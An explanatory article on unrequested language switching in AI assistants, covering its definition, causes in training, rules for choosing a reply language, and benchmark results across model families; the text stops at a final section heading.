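# Unrequested Language Switching in Preference-Tuned AI Assistants

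## What unrequested language switching is and how assistants are trained

Unrequested language switching occurs when an AI assistant produces a reply, line or word in a language that the user neither asked for nor would expect from the context. For example, an assistant sometimes answers an Arabic question in English when nothing in the conversation calls for English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this error "language confusion", and later research has kept the name. The error was the normal outcome for some models of the time. When given Arabic prompts in that study, Llama 2 70B Instruct, an assistant model that Meta released in 2023, wrote every line in Arabic in only 0.3% of its replies.

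In full-response switching, the entire answer is in the wrong language. In one example, a Japanese prompt asked for a short text on the effects of rowing exercise, and Llama 3 70B Instruct, a later Meta model, produced an English article with a title and headings. In line-level switching, one or more lines are in the wrong language. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, began answering a Chinese question about the everyday uses of oil in Chinese, but switched to German halfway through the first list item and wrote the next sentence in German too. In word-level switching, individual words are in the wrong language. Cohere's Command R was explaining digital citizenship to Korean primary-school pupils when it used the English word "would" in the middle of a sentence, then continued in Korean.

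The stray fragment can be in a language other than English and can be unrelated to the prompt. In a Spanish conversation about the parts of a news story, a model wrote the first seven letters of "epígrafes" and finished the word with two Chinese characters that mean "collapse". This is a third-language intrusion, which is a fragment of a language that appears nowhere in the prompt, inside an otherwise correct reply.

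### What does not count as the error

Definitions of unrequested language switching vary slightly in scope. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) describes it as a response in a language other than the one requested, typically English. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) also includes cases where the request is only implicit and replies that change language partway. The broader definition fits ordinary use better, since people who write in Arabic rarely specify that they want an answer in Arabic.

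Multilingual people mix languages all the time. Linguists call this code-switching, and it is not a mistake. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean–English prompts, gives the example of a gym question written in English with the Korean terms for "warm-up set" and "exercise". English supplies the grammar, which makes it the matrix language, and the native speakers who checked such prompts expected an English answer. A reply in Korean would be an error, even though the user wrote some Korean.

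Switching on request is not an error either. A user who writes in English and asks for an essay in Korean should get Korean, not English. Researchers who want to study only the errors therefore have to keep translation requests out of their data. *TLPO* (2026), a training method against language confusion, did this by dropping every prompt that contained characters foreign to the target language. This crude filter probably also removed harmless questions that contained a foreign acronym.

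Loanwords, names and technical terms are harder to separate from unrequested switching, because a Japanese writer may naturally use the Latin letters "AI" in a Japanese sentence. Marchisio and colleagues counted only English words that do not normally occur in text of the target language, and ignored capitalized words, which are often names or acronyms. Oh and colleagues did not count isolated foreign words at all, reasoning that repeating a user's own term can be the right thing to do. Any count of word-level switching depends on which words are excluded.

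### Older forms of the problem

Unrequested language switching appeared in machine translation before it appeared in chat assistants. Many multilingual translation systems use a single model for all languages, and a tag at the start of the input names the target language. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) described "off-target translation", in which the system ignores the tag and translates into the wrong language. They trained their system on about 55 million sentence pairs, each with English on one side, and then tested it on language pairs it had never seen, such as French to German. It returned one French sentence unchanged and translated another as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal", a mix of English and French with no German.

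Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured how common this was. They trained a system on ten languages, each paired with English, and tested it on the 90 directions among those ten. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, rising to 95% from Turkish to Gujarati. Across all directions, 77% of the wrong-language translations were in English, although English was never the source or the target.

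Scarce data cannot fully explain the problem. Translation between languages with the most data, such as French and German, went wrong 27% of the time, more often than translation between a language with plenty of data and one with little. Chen and colleagues point to two other causes. The model produces English far more often than any other language during training, which gives English an advantage. The signal for the target language also becomes less distinct inside the model, partly because languages share many of the word pieces from which it builds its output. Giving each language its own output vocabulary cut the error rate to 5% but made the model about two-thirds larger.

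A failure closer to the assistant's appeared in models that had learned many languages and then learned a task in English alone. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) trained a Google model on text in 101 languages, then fine-tuned it on English examples of a reading task in which the correct answer is a phrase copied from a passage. On Spanish passages, it sometimes answered "six years" where the text had "seis años". One Russian answer, the word for chloroplast, began in Latin letters and ended in Cyrillic. Xue and colleagues called this accidental translation. They guessed that English-only fine-tuning steadily lowers the probability of all other languages, until English becomes the most likely answer to any question. As a remedy, they mixed some of the original multilingual text into the fine-tuning, one part in a hundred. Consistent with their guess, this cut answers that did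 not appear in the passage by more than 70% in the two smallest versions of the model, where accidental translation made up at least half of such errors.

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022) tracked the same process over time. They taught mT5 to summarize English articles and then gave it articles in other languages, which it often summarized partly in English. In one version, they froze the model and trained only a short prefix added to the input. The longer they trained that prefix on English, the more unwanted English appeared in the summaries. In the other version, they trained the whole model, and by the first saved checkpoint more than 60% of the characters in its summaries of Russian and Thai articles came from the basic character set of English. Larger models did much better. The smallest model trained this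 way never summarized a Russian article in Russian, while the largest did so 57.5% of the time.

Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, explain such cases somewhat differently. They argue that fine-tuning pushes a model toward using the same internal representations for text in any language. This helps the model classify text but makes it worse at writing, which requires knowing which language to use. Training against this effect reduced accidental translation by 68%. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could lose information about the target language and tend toward English when that happens.

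None of these experiments involved preference tuning, the training on human or automated judgments that shapes today's assistants. Wrong-language output can therefore arise without preference tuning, and training on a narrow set of English examples is enough to cause it.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list. A typical scheme splits "I love singing" into "I", "love", "sing" and "ing". The list for mT5 has 250,000 entries and covers all 101 of its languages, so tokens from Arabic, English and Chinese are all candidates each time the model chooses the next token.

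To write, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. A program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. The program usually picks by sampling, a random draw that favors more likely tokens and excludes very unlikely ones. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown". The most likely continuation is "fox", but "dog" and the Chinese word for fox also have some probability. If the program draws the Chinese word, the model bases every later prediction on text that includes it.

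An assistant has no separate setting that fixes the language of its reply. The language depends on the tokens the model generates one at a time, and it can change by mistake even when a suitable word in the right language is available. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched language by mistake. A token in the right language was among the model's three most likely choices 99.29% of the time.

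### The stages of training

In the first and largest stage of training, a model learns only to predict hidden tokens in enormous amounts of text, adjusting after each prediction. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer it. When Marchisio and colleagues gave the base version of Command R an instruction in a language other than English, it often translated the instruction instead of carrying it out. They expect any base model to switch languages occasionally because its training text contains translations and stray foreign words.

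Much of that text comes from the web, where English dominates. Common Crawl, an organization whose archive of web pages underlies many training sets, acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its data, and in December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* reports that 49.5% of websites used English in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, accepts W3Techs' surveys of web technology but calls its language figures biased.

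Shares of websites are only a rough guide to a model's training data, because developers choose the mixture. The English-only predecessor of mT5 was trained on a collection that excluded every page a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. For mT5, Xue and colleagues used 71 monthly web archives to find enough text in rarer languages, and sampled those languages more often than their share of the pages. They call the choice a zero-sum game, because the model memorizes a small language if its text is repeated too often but learns a large one badly if it sees too little of it.

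Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model is still trained to predict text, but the text is now example prompts and answers, so it learns to reply. English can dominate this data even when the developer wants a multilingual assistant. Marchisio and colleagues built a multilingual mixture for Command R that was still 90% English because examples in other languages were scarce, and most of the other 10% was machine-translated. They tested the results on prompts in 15 languages, each of which called for an answer in the same language. For the base model, 86.2% of replies were in the right language on every line. Fine-tuning on English alone lowered this to 77.8%, while fine-tuning on the multilingual mixture raised it to 98.3%.

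In preference tuning, each training item has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Some developers first train a reward model to score answers as the judges would, then train the assistant to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without a reward model. Marchisio and colleagues made half of their preference data multilingual, a far larger share than in their SFT mixture. A pair whose answers are both in the same language does not directly teach the assistant which language to use, but a pair can do so if only one answer stays in the right language. *TLPO* built such pairs for a DPO baseline by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and pairing one that stayed in the right language with one that did not.

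Some assistants go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Nobody supplies an example solution to imitate, so training reinforces whichever language the model used in its successful solutions. A program that checks only the final number gives the same credit to a solution in Korean as to one in English. There is only indirect evidence about which language this training favors. Oh and colleagues compared versions of two open model families, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo, on prompts that mixed Korean and English. Preference-tuned versions answered in Korean more often than the base models did, and RLVR versions moved part of the way back toward English. The researchers hypothesize that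 the models reach correct results more reliably in English.

The training stages after the first aim to produce better answers, and a better answer is presumably one the user can read. On the 15-language prompts, tuning raised the share of Command R's replies that were entirely in the right language from 86.3% to 98.6%, but lowered Llama 2 70B's share from 97.5% to 48.3%. The comparison covers tuning as a whole, so it cannot show which stage caused the drop. Oh and colleagues tested five assistants, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and all of them wrote in the right language almost every time when the prompt named it. Inability is therefore not a good explanation for the error, and the user's language is usually obvious. Why does training for better answers sometimes leave this error in place and sometimes create it?

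## Which language an assistant should answer in

Users seldom say which language they want a reply in, so researchers compare replies with an expected language, the one that competent human readers judge the user to want. This judgment takes no effort for most prompts. It is harder when a sentence mixes two languages, and harder still when an instruction in one language concerns a text in another.

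### Named languages and single-language prompts

An assistant should answer in the language a user explicitly requests, but few users request one, so the assistant usually has to infer it. Oh and colleagues examined 335 conversations that mixed Korean and English in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Users named the output language in only 45 of them, about 13%, and many of those were translation requests.

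If a prompt is in one language and names no other, the answer should be in the language of the prompt. Marchisio and colleagues relied on this rule in their 15-language tests. The rule applies to the reply as a whole, which can still include a few foreign words. For example, someone who asks in English how to order coffee politely in Lisbon wants an English answer that contains some Portuguese.

### Sentences that mix two languages

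For a mixed sentence, Oh and colleagues expect an answer in the matrix language, as with the English gym question that contained two Korean terms. They identify the matrix language by word order and by grammatical parts such as particles, tense markers and sentence endings.

One example is a question about which library to use for web scraping in Python. Every noun in the question is English, but the verbs are Korean, and Korean particles after the nouns show their roles in the sentence, so the answer should be in Korean.

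The rule assumes that people build their sentences in the language they want to read. That is usually reasonable, since a person who can write a question in English can probably follow an English answer. But a Korean speaker who is still learning English may build an English sentence and use Korean for the words they don't know. That person might find a Korean answer easier, and the assistant couldn't tell this from the grammar of the question.

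In a pilot by Oh and colleagues, the language people expected for a piece of writing depended on the word used to request it. The English word "essay" suggested an essay in English, and the Korean word suggested one in Korean, whatever the grammar around it. Annotators often disagreed about such prompts, so the researchers reworded writing requests as questions before building the final set. The matrix-language rule therefore has much better support for questions than for requests to write something.

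### Instructions about a text in another language

Many prompts contain an instruction and a text for the assistant to work on. When the two are in different languages, the expected language of the answer depends on the task. Oh and colleagues expect an answer in the language of the instruction if the user wants to understand the text, and in the language of the text if the user wants to change or extend it.

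In one prompt, the user pastes an English passage about reducing sample bias and asks in Korean whether an AI wrote it. The answer should be in Korean. The same applies if the user asks for an explanation or summary of the passage. In another prompt, the user asks in Korean for a more formal version of two English sentences about a new feature. The revision should be in English, because the user didn't ask for a translation.

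Besides edits, the second group includes requests to continue a story, rewrite a passage in legal language or draft a reply to an update. A reply is a new text, but it will go to someone who wrote in the language of the update. The two rules make sense given who will read the result. An explanation is for the user, who presumably gave the instruction in the language they find more comfortable. An edited or drafted text is often for other people, who expect the language of the original.

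A correct reply to an editing request can contain two languages. An assistant may introduce the new text with a line such as "Here is the revised draft", which can reasonably be in the language of the instruction even when the draft is in another. Oh and colleagues judged only the text after such lines.

Some tasks fit neither group neatly. Summaries count as help with understanding, which is right for a Korean manager who wants to know what an English report contains. But if the manager wants a summary to paste at the top of the report, it should be in English, even though the instruction may be identical. Other prompts contain a request in each language. In one, the user asks in English for tips on making something go viral, describes in Korean a campaign to get people to spend a day without technology, and then asks in Korean how to spread the idea. The researchers counted a Korean answer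 as correct, though the English request at the start would have supported an English one.

### How annotators settled the expected language

Oh and colleagues set the rules themselves, then checked them against human judgment. They recruited six people at their own institution, three native speakers of English and three of Korean, all with at least a basic command of the other language. Each annotator imagined having written the prompt and chose whether they would expect a reply in English, Korean or either language. For the two-part prompts, the researchers told them to consider only the text produced by carrying out the instruction.

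Annotators also rated how bad a reply in another language would be. They chose "Trivial" if it would cause no inconvenience, "Uncomfortable" if they would accept it but name the language in later messages, and "Critical" if they would reject it and generate a new one with an explicit language instruction. They chose "Uncomfortable" or "Critical" for over 92% of the mixed sentences. For over 90% of the two-part instructions, at least two annotators chose one of those ratings.

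So these six annotators, at least, were rarely indifferent to a reply in the wrong language. The figures are less informative about how serious the error is, because they combine replies an annotator would tolerate with replies an annotator would reject. The annotators were also imagining a wrong reply rather than reacting to one they had just received. Their modest command of the second language probably mattered too, since someone with basic Korean has a stronger reason to reject a Korean answer than someone who reads both languages easily.

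Oh and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least two annotators agreed on the expected language. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn 299 ordinary prompts into mixed-language sentences, and kept 279 built on Korean grammar and 258 built on English grammar. If each original prompt yielded one sentence of each kind, as these totals suggest, they discarded about 7% of the Korean-based sentences and 14% of the English-based ones. They also tried 60 instruction templates in each direction, and dropped three with a Korean instruction and six with an English one. They made ten prompts from each remaining template by varying the text and placing the instruction before or after it.

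Discarding the disputed prompts makes the test fair, since an assistant that gets the remaining ones wrong has missed something most people would see. But it also removes the cases in which an assistant most needs guidance. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyze the disagreements, so it is unclear whether the annotators found either language acceptable or firmly expected different ones. If either language is acceptable, an assistant could use either, but if expectations conflict, it might do better to ask which language the user wants.

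The researchers' method of making mixed sentences excluded other hard cases. GPT-4o swapped nouns and noun phrases from one language into the other and left the grammar alone, so every sentence had a clear matrix language. People who mix languages freely may switch grammars halfway through a sentence, leaving no clear matrix language. The evidence is also limited to Korean and English. The researchers made similar Chinese-English and Indonesian-English sentences, but had no native speakers confirm which answer people would expect.

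### Conversations that change language

These judgments all concern a single message, but people also change language between messages. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, observed this in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole. The Creole, which the two islands spell differently, is called Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba. Forty-two university students each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, first about university life and then about local food and culture. Eighteen talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The chatbot always opened in English, but participants knew they could answer in any language and switch at any time.

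The students sent 479 messages, and only 13 of these mixed languages. They more often changed language between messages. Among the students who talked to Llama, 54% did so at least once in the university conversation and 42% in the cultural one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 28% and 67%. In the cultural conversation, students often went back and forth between English and the Creole, so changing language did not mean they had stopped using the previous one.

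English was the most common language in both conversations, but the topic may have influenced the choice. On average, students wrote 15% of their messages about university in the Creole or Spanish, compared with 24% of those about food and culture. This increase was not statistically significant for the whole sample, but it was for the GPT-5.5 group, where the share rose from 3% to 22%. The Llama group stayed at about 24%. The researchers did not assign the chatbots at random, so the models may not have caused the difference between the groups. Bush and colleagues found a similar shift among 20 international students in Curaçao whose university teaches only in English. The share of these students' messages written in English fell from 99% to 87% when the topic changed to food and culture.

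A user's background was a poor guide to which language an assistant should answer in. Among the 42 local students, 74% mainly spoke the Creole with their family and 83% with their friends, yet two-thirds named English as the language they mostly used with AI. Students who called themselves more familiar with AI switched languages less. Bush and colleagues suggest that these students may have learned to expect better results in English. If so, they chose English partly to accommodate the technology.

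Bush and colleagues conclude that an assistant should identify the language of each new message and reply in it. They warn that a system that picks one language for the whole session "locks itself into a decision that the user has yet to make". The warning is sensible, but the study is stronger evidence about how people write than about what they want to read. Both models were instructed to reply in the language of the latest message, and the study did not include a chatbot that kept to one language, so participants could not compare the two approaches. The English opening probably increased the use of English, and 22 of the 64 people who started the study did not finish it.

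Matching the language of the latest message can also go wrong. One participant wrote in Papiamentu, and the chatbot answered in Spanish. The participant replied in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" The chatbot's instructions were to match the language of the last message with "no exceptions", which would have meant replying in English. An explicit request for a language has to take priority over the language it is written in.

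An assistant's own mistake can also affect the messages that follow. Another participant wrote in English about eating beans, the chatbot asked its next question in Dutch, and the participant answered in Dutch. A program that checked only that answer would classify the participant as a Dutch speaker and continue in Dutch. Very short messages are unreliable too, because they may contain too little text to identify the language. Bush and colleagues found many messages too short to distinguish Papiamentu from Papiamento, so they counted the two together. A full sentence in a new language is good evidence that the user has switched, but for a one-word answer or the name of a dish, the earlier conversation is probably a better guide.

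An assistant that has chosen a language may also have to choose a script. Some people, including many Urdu speakers, type a language in Latin letters even though it has its own script. The chatbot was instructed to reply to them in the native script. Some of them would presumably rather read the script they type in, but the study did not test which they preferred.

### What developers write down

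OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer (also called the operator), which is the business that builds a product on the model. The user's instructions come third. Guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override, come last.

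OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives tone and style as examples of defaults that context can override, and truthfulness and objectivity as examples of those that only an explicit instruction can change. Reply language seems closer to style. If English were the default, a message in Arabic would then be enough to override it, without the user asking for Arabic. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions to the Model Spec since the 2025 version, made in December 2025 and August 2026, on subjects such as teenage users and false premises, but mention no change to the language of replies.

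The ranking matters most when the developer and the user want different languages. Suppose a Dutch insurer tells its assistant to answer customers in Dutch, and a customer writes in Turkish. Since the developer outranks the user, the assistant should answer in Dutch even if the customer asks for Turkish. But OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction. If the insurer asked for "simple, polite Dutch", it may have been thinking about tone and never have considered a customer who reads no Dutch. The assistant might then answer in simple, polite Turkish. If the insurer had explained that its staff must be able to check every conversation and read only Dutch, the assistant would have to answer in Dutch.

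A developer may also write instructions in English without saying which language the assistant should reply in. These instructions do not conflict with a user's message in Turkish, so the developer's higher rank is no reason to answer in English.

Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. When it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean toward treating the earlier context as still relevant. A user who writes "answer in Spanish from now on" and then asks the next question in English, as a language learner might, has not withdrawn the request. Following the language of each new message therefore works best as a default for users who have not stated a preference.

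When the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. For most mixed-language prompts, asking which language to answer in would be trivial, since human readers agree on the answer. Asking is easier to justify before a long piece of writing, such as an essay requested in a sentence that is half in Korean, because a wrong guess would waste the whole text.

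If a user asks in English about a German contract, the contract's language is no reason to answer in German. Even a line in the contract requiring German replies wouldn't change this, because OpenAI gives no authority by default to quoted text, attached files or web search results, and tells its models to treat any instructions inside them as information.

The user or the developer can give such material some authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer pastes in a customer's saved preferences and tells the assistant to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that would affect the substance of its behavior. The preferences include a fixed closing line, which the assistant should use, and a demand for shipping discounts, which it should refuse. A saved preference for replies in Spanish would presumably count as style, so the assistant should follow it.

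This fits both the rule for questions about a text, which an assistant should answer in the language of the instruction, and the different rule for edits. A user who asks in Korean for corrections to an English letter wants a corrected English letter, so the request calls for a reply in English, even though the letter's language alone would not.

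## How language switching is measured and how model families score

Human readers can best judge whether a reply is in the right language, but a developer may need to check thousands of replies each time a model changes. Researchers therefore choose prompts whose expected language is unambiguous and use a program to check the replies. The best-known test of this kind is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024.

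### The prompts

The benchmark covers Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In its 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same one, as with a question in Chinese about how to clean and look after chopsticks. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English and requests an answer in one of the other 14 languages, for instance with "Reply in Turkish". People may do this because they need a text in a language they do not speak, and a business may prefer to perfect a single English prompt rather than one for each market.

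Most of the monolingual prompts came from existing collections, which included original questions and machine translations. The researchers also commissioned new prompts from native speakers of Japanese, Korean, Spanish and French. The cross-lingual prompts came in equal parts from a synthetic collection called Okapi, ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and a set of "complex prompts" that annotators wrote for the benchmark. The complex prompts had a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 for Okapi and 18 for the ChatGPT conversations.

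Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that call for a single word or phrase, a list, code, equations or a format such as HTML, because language detectors do badly on such text. They also removed questions about subjects such as American national parks, where a correct answer may be full of English names. These exclusions make the detected errors more likely to be real, but they leave out much of what people ask assistants to do.

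### From replies to pass rates

Each model writes at most 100 tokens per prompt. A program splits the reply at its line breaks and passes every line of more than four words to fastText, a tool that predicts the language of a text. If any of these lines is in the wrong language, the whole reply fails. The rule is strict because a single lapse can make a reply jarring or hard to understand.

The word-level check depends on the script. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian replies, the program looks for lower-case English words from a standard dictionary file. In the nine languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for any character outside that alphabet. The researchers decided against using a language model. In earlier research, models scored only 79 to 86 out of 100 at finding language changes between words, on a measure that penalizes both missed changes and false alarms.

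The program then calculates three scores, the line-level pass rate (LPR), the word-level pass rate (WPR) and the language confusion pass rate (LCPR):

LPR = replies with no wrong line ÷ all replies

WPR = replies with no wrong line and no wrong word ÷ replies with no wrong line

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

LCPR is the harmonic mean of LPR and WPR, an average that stays close to the lower value when the two are far apart. Suppose 20 of 100 replies have a line in the wrong language, and 8 of the other 80 have a word in the wrong language. LPR is then 80%, WPR is 72 out of 80, or 90%, and LCPR is 84.7%. LCPR is therefore higher than the share of replies with no detected error, which is 72% in this example.

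WPR can be very misleading by itself because it ignores every reply that failed the line check. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic, its WPR is 100%. Its LPR is 1% and its LCPR about 2%, which is much closer to what users would experience. None of Llama 3 70B Instruct's replies to Korean prompts passed the line check, so its WPR could not be calculated, yet the published results give it as 100%.

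### Scores in 2024

The table shows LPR, in percent, for six of the twelve assistants that Marchisio and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are historical. "Refresh" is Cohere's name for an updated version of a model.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Cross-lingual, complex prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
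| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

The averages don't show how much scores vary by language. Llama 3 passed on 98.3% of Spanish prompts, 31.0% of German prompts and no Korean prompts. Mistral Large passed on every French prompt and 98% of German prompts, but only 19% of Hindi prompts.

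Another measure, the share of individual lines in the right language, helps show how replies failed. For Llama 3 on monolingual prompts, 47.3% of lines were in the right language, barely more than the 46.0% of replies that passed, so its failed replies were usually entirely in the wrong language. On cross-lingual prompts, 53.4% of its lines were right but only 30.3% of its replies passed, so many of the failed replies must have mixed the requested language with another.

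A model's family does not reliably predict its score. Llama went from 46.0% to 99.0% between versions 3 and 3.1. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same contrast in the much smaller 8B versions. Llama 3 8B often switched languages, mostly to English, while Llama 3.1 8B had a nearly perfect LPR. A copy of Llama 3 8B that another developer had fine-tuned on multilingual examples also had a nearly perfect LPR, which suggests that the training data was the cause. All the models in the table are tuned assistants, so whether a model was tuned cannot explain why some passed twice as often as others.

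Command R and GPT-4o scored almost the same on monolingual prompts but 24 points apart on cross-lingual ones. Continuing in the user's language is evidently easier than switching to another on request. Command R also did better when the language request was a separate instruction, such as "Reply in French", than when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". It passed 86.7% of the time with the separate instruction at the start of the prompt and 85.1% with it at the end, but only 69.0% when the language was part of the task. These figures probably cover only some of the prompts, since all three are higher than the model's overall score. The position made little difference for GPT-4.

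Every model did worst on the complex prompts. Command R's pass rate fell from 89.7% on the prompts from ChatGPT conversations to 39.0% on the complex ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 97.6% to 82.1%. One complex prompt gives the model an English text and asks it to extract the statistical techniques mentioned, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarize the text in 100 words, all in Turkish.

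Marchisio and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than length. They divided the complex prompts into three groups by length and found no consistent pattern. Command R scored lowest on the middle group (28.1%) and somewhat higher on the longest prompts (38.0%). But GPT-4 dropped from 89.3% on the shortest prompts to about 72% on the other two groups, so length may matter for some models. Some failures may also be defensible, because a model that has to extract terms from an English text has a reason to leave some of them in English.

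### Scores for newer models

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on the model of that name, gives newer cross-lingual scores on the benchmark. Command R+ Refresh, by then an older model, still led with 95.5%. Command A and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B followed with 93.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 91.8%, Llama 3.3 70B with 91.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 with 90.6%, and GPT-4o with 88.9%. Mistral Large 2 was far behind at 75.9%. Cohere was comparing its own models with competitors' on a benchmark its researchers built, but the method is public, so others can repeat the test.

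GPT-4o had scored 92.4% the year before, and chance is unlikely to explain the 3.5-point drop. When Marchisio and colleagues ran the monolingual test five times on Command R and Command R+, each model's average LPR varied by no more than half a point. Command R+ Refresh scored almost the same in both publications, which suggests that the test was the same and that OpenAI had changed its model. Whatever the cause, a gap of two or three points between scores from different reports does not show that one model is better.

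OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published scores on the original benchmark for their later models. Researchers still use the benchmark's prompts, but not always in the same way. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* reports LPR with four example questions and answers before each prompt, which makes it a different test. For models released since early 2025, the evidence comes mainly from other tests.

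*Language Confusion Gate*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, measures language switching with a translation test. The researchers took English sentences whose reference translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai contain no Latin letters, and counted the model translations that contained any. They counted Chinese or Japanese characters separately. Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% by GPT-5-Chat, 1.06% by DeepSeek-v3.1 and 1.21% by Grok 4. The team's own Qwen3-235B had the highest rate of the 14 commercial models, at 5.07%. Chinese or Japanese characters appeared in 2.27% of Qwen3-235B's translations and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's. These rates are low partly because a translation request names the language and the output is short. They may also include a few harmless cases, such as a brand name that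 the model left in Latin letters and the human translator did not.

More recent models have done worse on longer tasks. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as agents, meaning assistants that carry out a task in many steps using software tools, on tasks in 23 languages. Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged whether everything the agent showed the user, including remarks between steps, was in the right language. On tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, all five agents passed at least 94.7% of the time. When they had to write a travel or shopping plan in a fixed format, GPT-5.6 Terra passed 90.0% of the time, Qwen 3.8 Max 75.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 61.8% and Qwen 3.7 Max 57.5%.

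The ranking depended on the task. In conversations with a simulated customer, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most consistent of the five, at 95.0%, and GPT-5.6 Terra the least, at 82.5%. All five did worse in languages with little training data, such as Khmer, Lao and Tamil, than in widely used ones. The difference ranged from 3.7 points for Claude to 14.8 for Gemini.

Of 2,000 failing agents that Kuang and colleagues examined, 91.2% had switched to English. Many of the lapses were small. The researchers read 20 of the failed planning tasks, and in 13 of them the agent had introduced the plan with an English sentence such as "Let me compile a travel plan now". A pass rate of 61.8% therefore doesn't mean that 38% of users would get a plan they couldn't read. It does show that a model can be nearly flawless in ordinary exchanges and still lapse often when it has to follow a format and use tools. The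 Language Confusion Benchmark excludes most tasks of that kind.

Harder problems can also trigger language switching. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight open models mathematics problems in eight languages, at four difficulty levels from school exercises to olympiad questions. They told each model to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On Chinese problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think gave its final answer in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the easiest level and 13.9% at the next. On Bengali problems, the share of final answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5% for a 7B model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although the model solved slightly more of the harder problems than of the easier ones.

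Four of the five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, fell below 90% in at least six of the eight languages at the hardest level. The fifth, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, stayed above 90% in all eight. Of the three models without this extra reasoning, two never fell below 90% and the third did so in one language. The four reasoning models that fell short are all small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the large commercial assistants. Several of those small models would have seemed reliable if tested only on easy questions.

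### One name for different measures

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when they have the same name. In *TLPO*, WPR is the share of all words that contain only characters of the target language, whereas Marchisio and colleagues define it as a share of replies. Suppose a model writes 100 replies of 100 words each, and every reply contains one wrong word that the checks can detect. WPR is 99% by the definition in *TLPO* and zero by Marchisio and colleagues' original definition. *TLPO* adds a response pass rate, the share of replies with no wrong word, which is also zero in this example.

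*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) uses a "language precision rate" (LPR) and a "word precision rate" (WPR). Its LPR is the share of sentences in which at least 90% of the tokens are in the target language, so a 20-token sentence with one token in the wrong language still passes. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) instead reports error rates averaged over tokens, lines and whole responses.

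The share of words in the wrong language measures how much of the text is wrong, while the share of replies measures how often a user will meet an error. An improvement from 95% to 99% is small on one scale and could be large on the other, so comparing two figures requires knowing which definition each uses.

### Language Confusion Entropy

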